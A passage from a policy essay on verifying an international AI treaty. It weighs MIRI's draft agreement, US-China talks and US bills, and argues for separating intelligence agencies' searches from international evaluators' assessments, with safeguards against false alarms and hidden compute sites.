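MIRI's drafters would probably answer that a missed violation could kill everyone, so the agreement should tolerate some false alarms. If they are right about the danger, that is a good reason to inspect on thin evidence but a much weaker reason to bomb on it, because a mistaken strike on a nuclear-armed state could also be catastrophic.

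Some smaller provisions could cause trouble too. Under the draft, anyone who exceeds the training limits without permission "shall be assumed" to be aiming at superintelligence. This stops violators from claiming innocent motives, but it also replaces a factual question with a worst-case assumption, so a company that miscounted its computing would fall into the same category as a secret military project.

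The rule against filtering information would also lead the CIA to keep its best tips to itself, because the technical body would have to share any tip about a site in China with Beijing. A Chinese engineer who reported a violation would risk being exposed too. The draft promises to protect whistleblowers' identities, but the details of a report can reveal who wrote it.

### Where policy stands in December 2026

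MIRI's drafters acknowledge that the political will for their agreement does not exist, and the talks under way are much less ambitious. The incident channel that the United States and China agreed on in September is part of a wider "Super Intelligence Dialogue", which was due to meet by November (Berkowitz, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, 2026). The two sides also plan to share methods for testing models (The Straits Times, *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition*, 2026). But they have not said publicly who would staff the channel or what would follow a warning (EconoTimes, *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear*, 2026).

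Presidents Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). The presidents are due to meet again in Miami in mid-December.

Outsiders would find it very hard to check whether a human was involved in a military decision, because the evidence would be inside each country's command system. Shared testing methods are a more useful start than trying to verify human involvement. If American and Chinese evaluators ran the same tests, they could at least argue about the same results. Neither approach determines who would assess evidence of a violation.

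Members of Congress have proposed three serious bills on advanced AI, none of which is law. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations of advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, *The strongest AI bills yet*, 2026). The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft, would also place government evaluators inside AI companies. Separately, the Super Intelligence Force has given leading developers until 31 December to hire outside safety auditors.

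Evaluators who worked inside companies would learn things an international inspectorate would later need to know, such as which records reveal a hidden training run. But they would be American officials reporting on American companies, and China would have little reason to accept their word. An international body could treat their reports as a declaration and test it, much as the IAEA tests a state's own accounts of its nuclear material.

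In July 2026, more than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies asked the US government to support international work on tools to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development." IFP, which analysed the letter, points out that it could cover many policies. IFP wants the government to prepare verification measures with China through the new dialogue, and to help build a data centre that outsiders could fully verify. The letter is also mildly encouraging for recruitment, since it suggests that some of the specialists an inspectorate would need agree with its purpose.

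### A false alarm and a hidden site

Two hypothetical cases help to compare these arrangements. In the first, which resembles Iraq in 2003, satellite images show large new chillers beside a warehouse, and an informant says the building houses a secret AI project. The building is a cold store for food. In the second, which resembles Natanz before 2002, a state has put 1,000 undeclared chips in an ordinary industrial building, enough to exceed the draft treaty's training limit in about a month.

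| Arrangement | The cold store | The hidden chips |
|---|---|---|
| International evaluators alone | They visit and clear the state | They probably never learn of the site |
| National agencies alone | They may accuse an innocent state | They have the best chance of finding it, but may not convince others |
| MIRI's draft | A visit clears the state, unless it or the accuser blocks the visit | An agency may find the site, but the United States or China can refuse inspection |
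| Agencies search, evaluators assess, no veto for the accused | A visit clears the state | Evaluators can confirm it if an agency or whistleblower gives them a lead |

International evaluators would therefore tend to miss violations, and national agencies would tend to see violations that are not there. MIRI's draft could produce either error. For example, China might refuse to open the cold store because it belonged to the army. American officials would then have only an informant, some photographs and a right to strike. If China really was hiding chips, it could use the same veto to conceal the proof.

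A rough calculation shows why it helps to separate searching from assessing. Suppose that five of 1,000 suspicious buildings contain prohibited projects. If an agency picks out four of those five, along with 5 per cent of the harmless buildings (about 50), only about 7 per cent of its accusations are correct.

Inspectors then visit all 54 buildings. Suppose they recognise 90 per cent of real projects and mistake 1 per cent of harmless buildings for real projects. On average they would confirm 3.6 real projects and 0.5 false ones, so 88 per cent of the confirmed accusations would be correct.

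The numbers are invented, but the result holds whenever violations are rare and inspectors learn more from a visit than from a satellite image. The benefit shrinks if inspectors simply trust the agency's file. They also need enough visits. MIRI's draft allows 20 challenge inspections a year in each country, so if all 54 buildings were in one country, inspecting them all would take nearly three years.

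Even the last arrangement in the table has two gaps. Nobody can inspect a site that no agency, company or whistleblower has noticed, and a government can ignore the evaluators, as the US and British governments did in 2003.

### Safeguards

An AI agreement could make both errors less likely with rules about tips, inspections and findings.

**Evaluators should get the evidence behind a tip.** They do not need an informant's name, but they should know whether he saw the site himself, when he was there and whether other reports come from the same person. An agency that loses faith in a source should have to withdraw the tip in writing. Evaluators should also be allowed to withhold tips and whistleblowers' reports from the accused government, which means changing the draft's rule against filtering.

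Before inspectors leave, the agency should write down what it expects them to see if the tip is right, and how much less confident in the tip it would be if they saw nothing. This makes it harder to explain away an empty building as concealment.

When inspectors' visits contradict an intelligence agency's estimate, the agency should have to explain in writing, within a fixed time of perhaps two weeks, whether it still holds its view and why. The British agencies never did this formally in early 2003. Other governments would then see the agency's reasons before they voted on sanctions, even though the rule could not force the agency to change its mind.

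**The accused state should not be able to veto inspections.** The agreement could let each power demand a fixed number of inspections a year without the other's consent. Andersson Sundén and colleagues suggest that unexplained computing activity should trigger inspections automatically, so that no state has to make the accusation. A great power might still refuse to let inspectors in, but it would then be openly breaking the agreement.

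**Evaluators should be free to answer "we cannot tell".** They should report separately on whether a state gave access and whether it carried out prohibited work. The other parties could then punish a state for refusing entry without claiming to know what is inside.

**Harsher action should require more proof.** A plausible tip should be enough to justify an inspectors' visit. Sanctions should require an assessment that evaluators have published and the accused state has had a chance to answer. Military action should require still stronger evidence, and a refusal to admit inspectors should not count as proof of a violation.

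Following these rules takes time that a government may think it does not have, as in 2003. Chips offer a partial solution because their owner can switch them off. MIRI's draft already requires this at declared data centres when inspectors cannot tell what the chips are doing. A similar pause could apply to a disputed site, with inspectors there to confirm that the chips stay off until evaluators finish their work. A rival could abuse this to shut down a competitor's business, so the pause would need a time limit, and an accuser whose claims repeatedly failed should have to pay for the lost computing. The pause would also not prevent the use of a copy of the model that had already been moved elsewhere.
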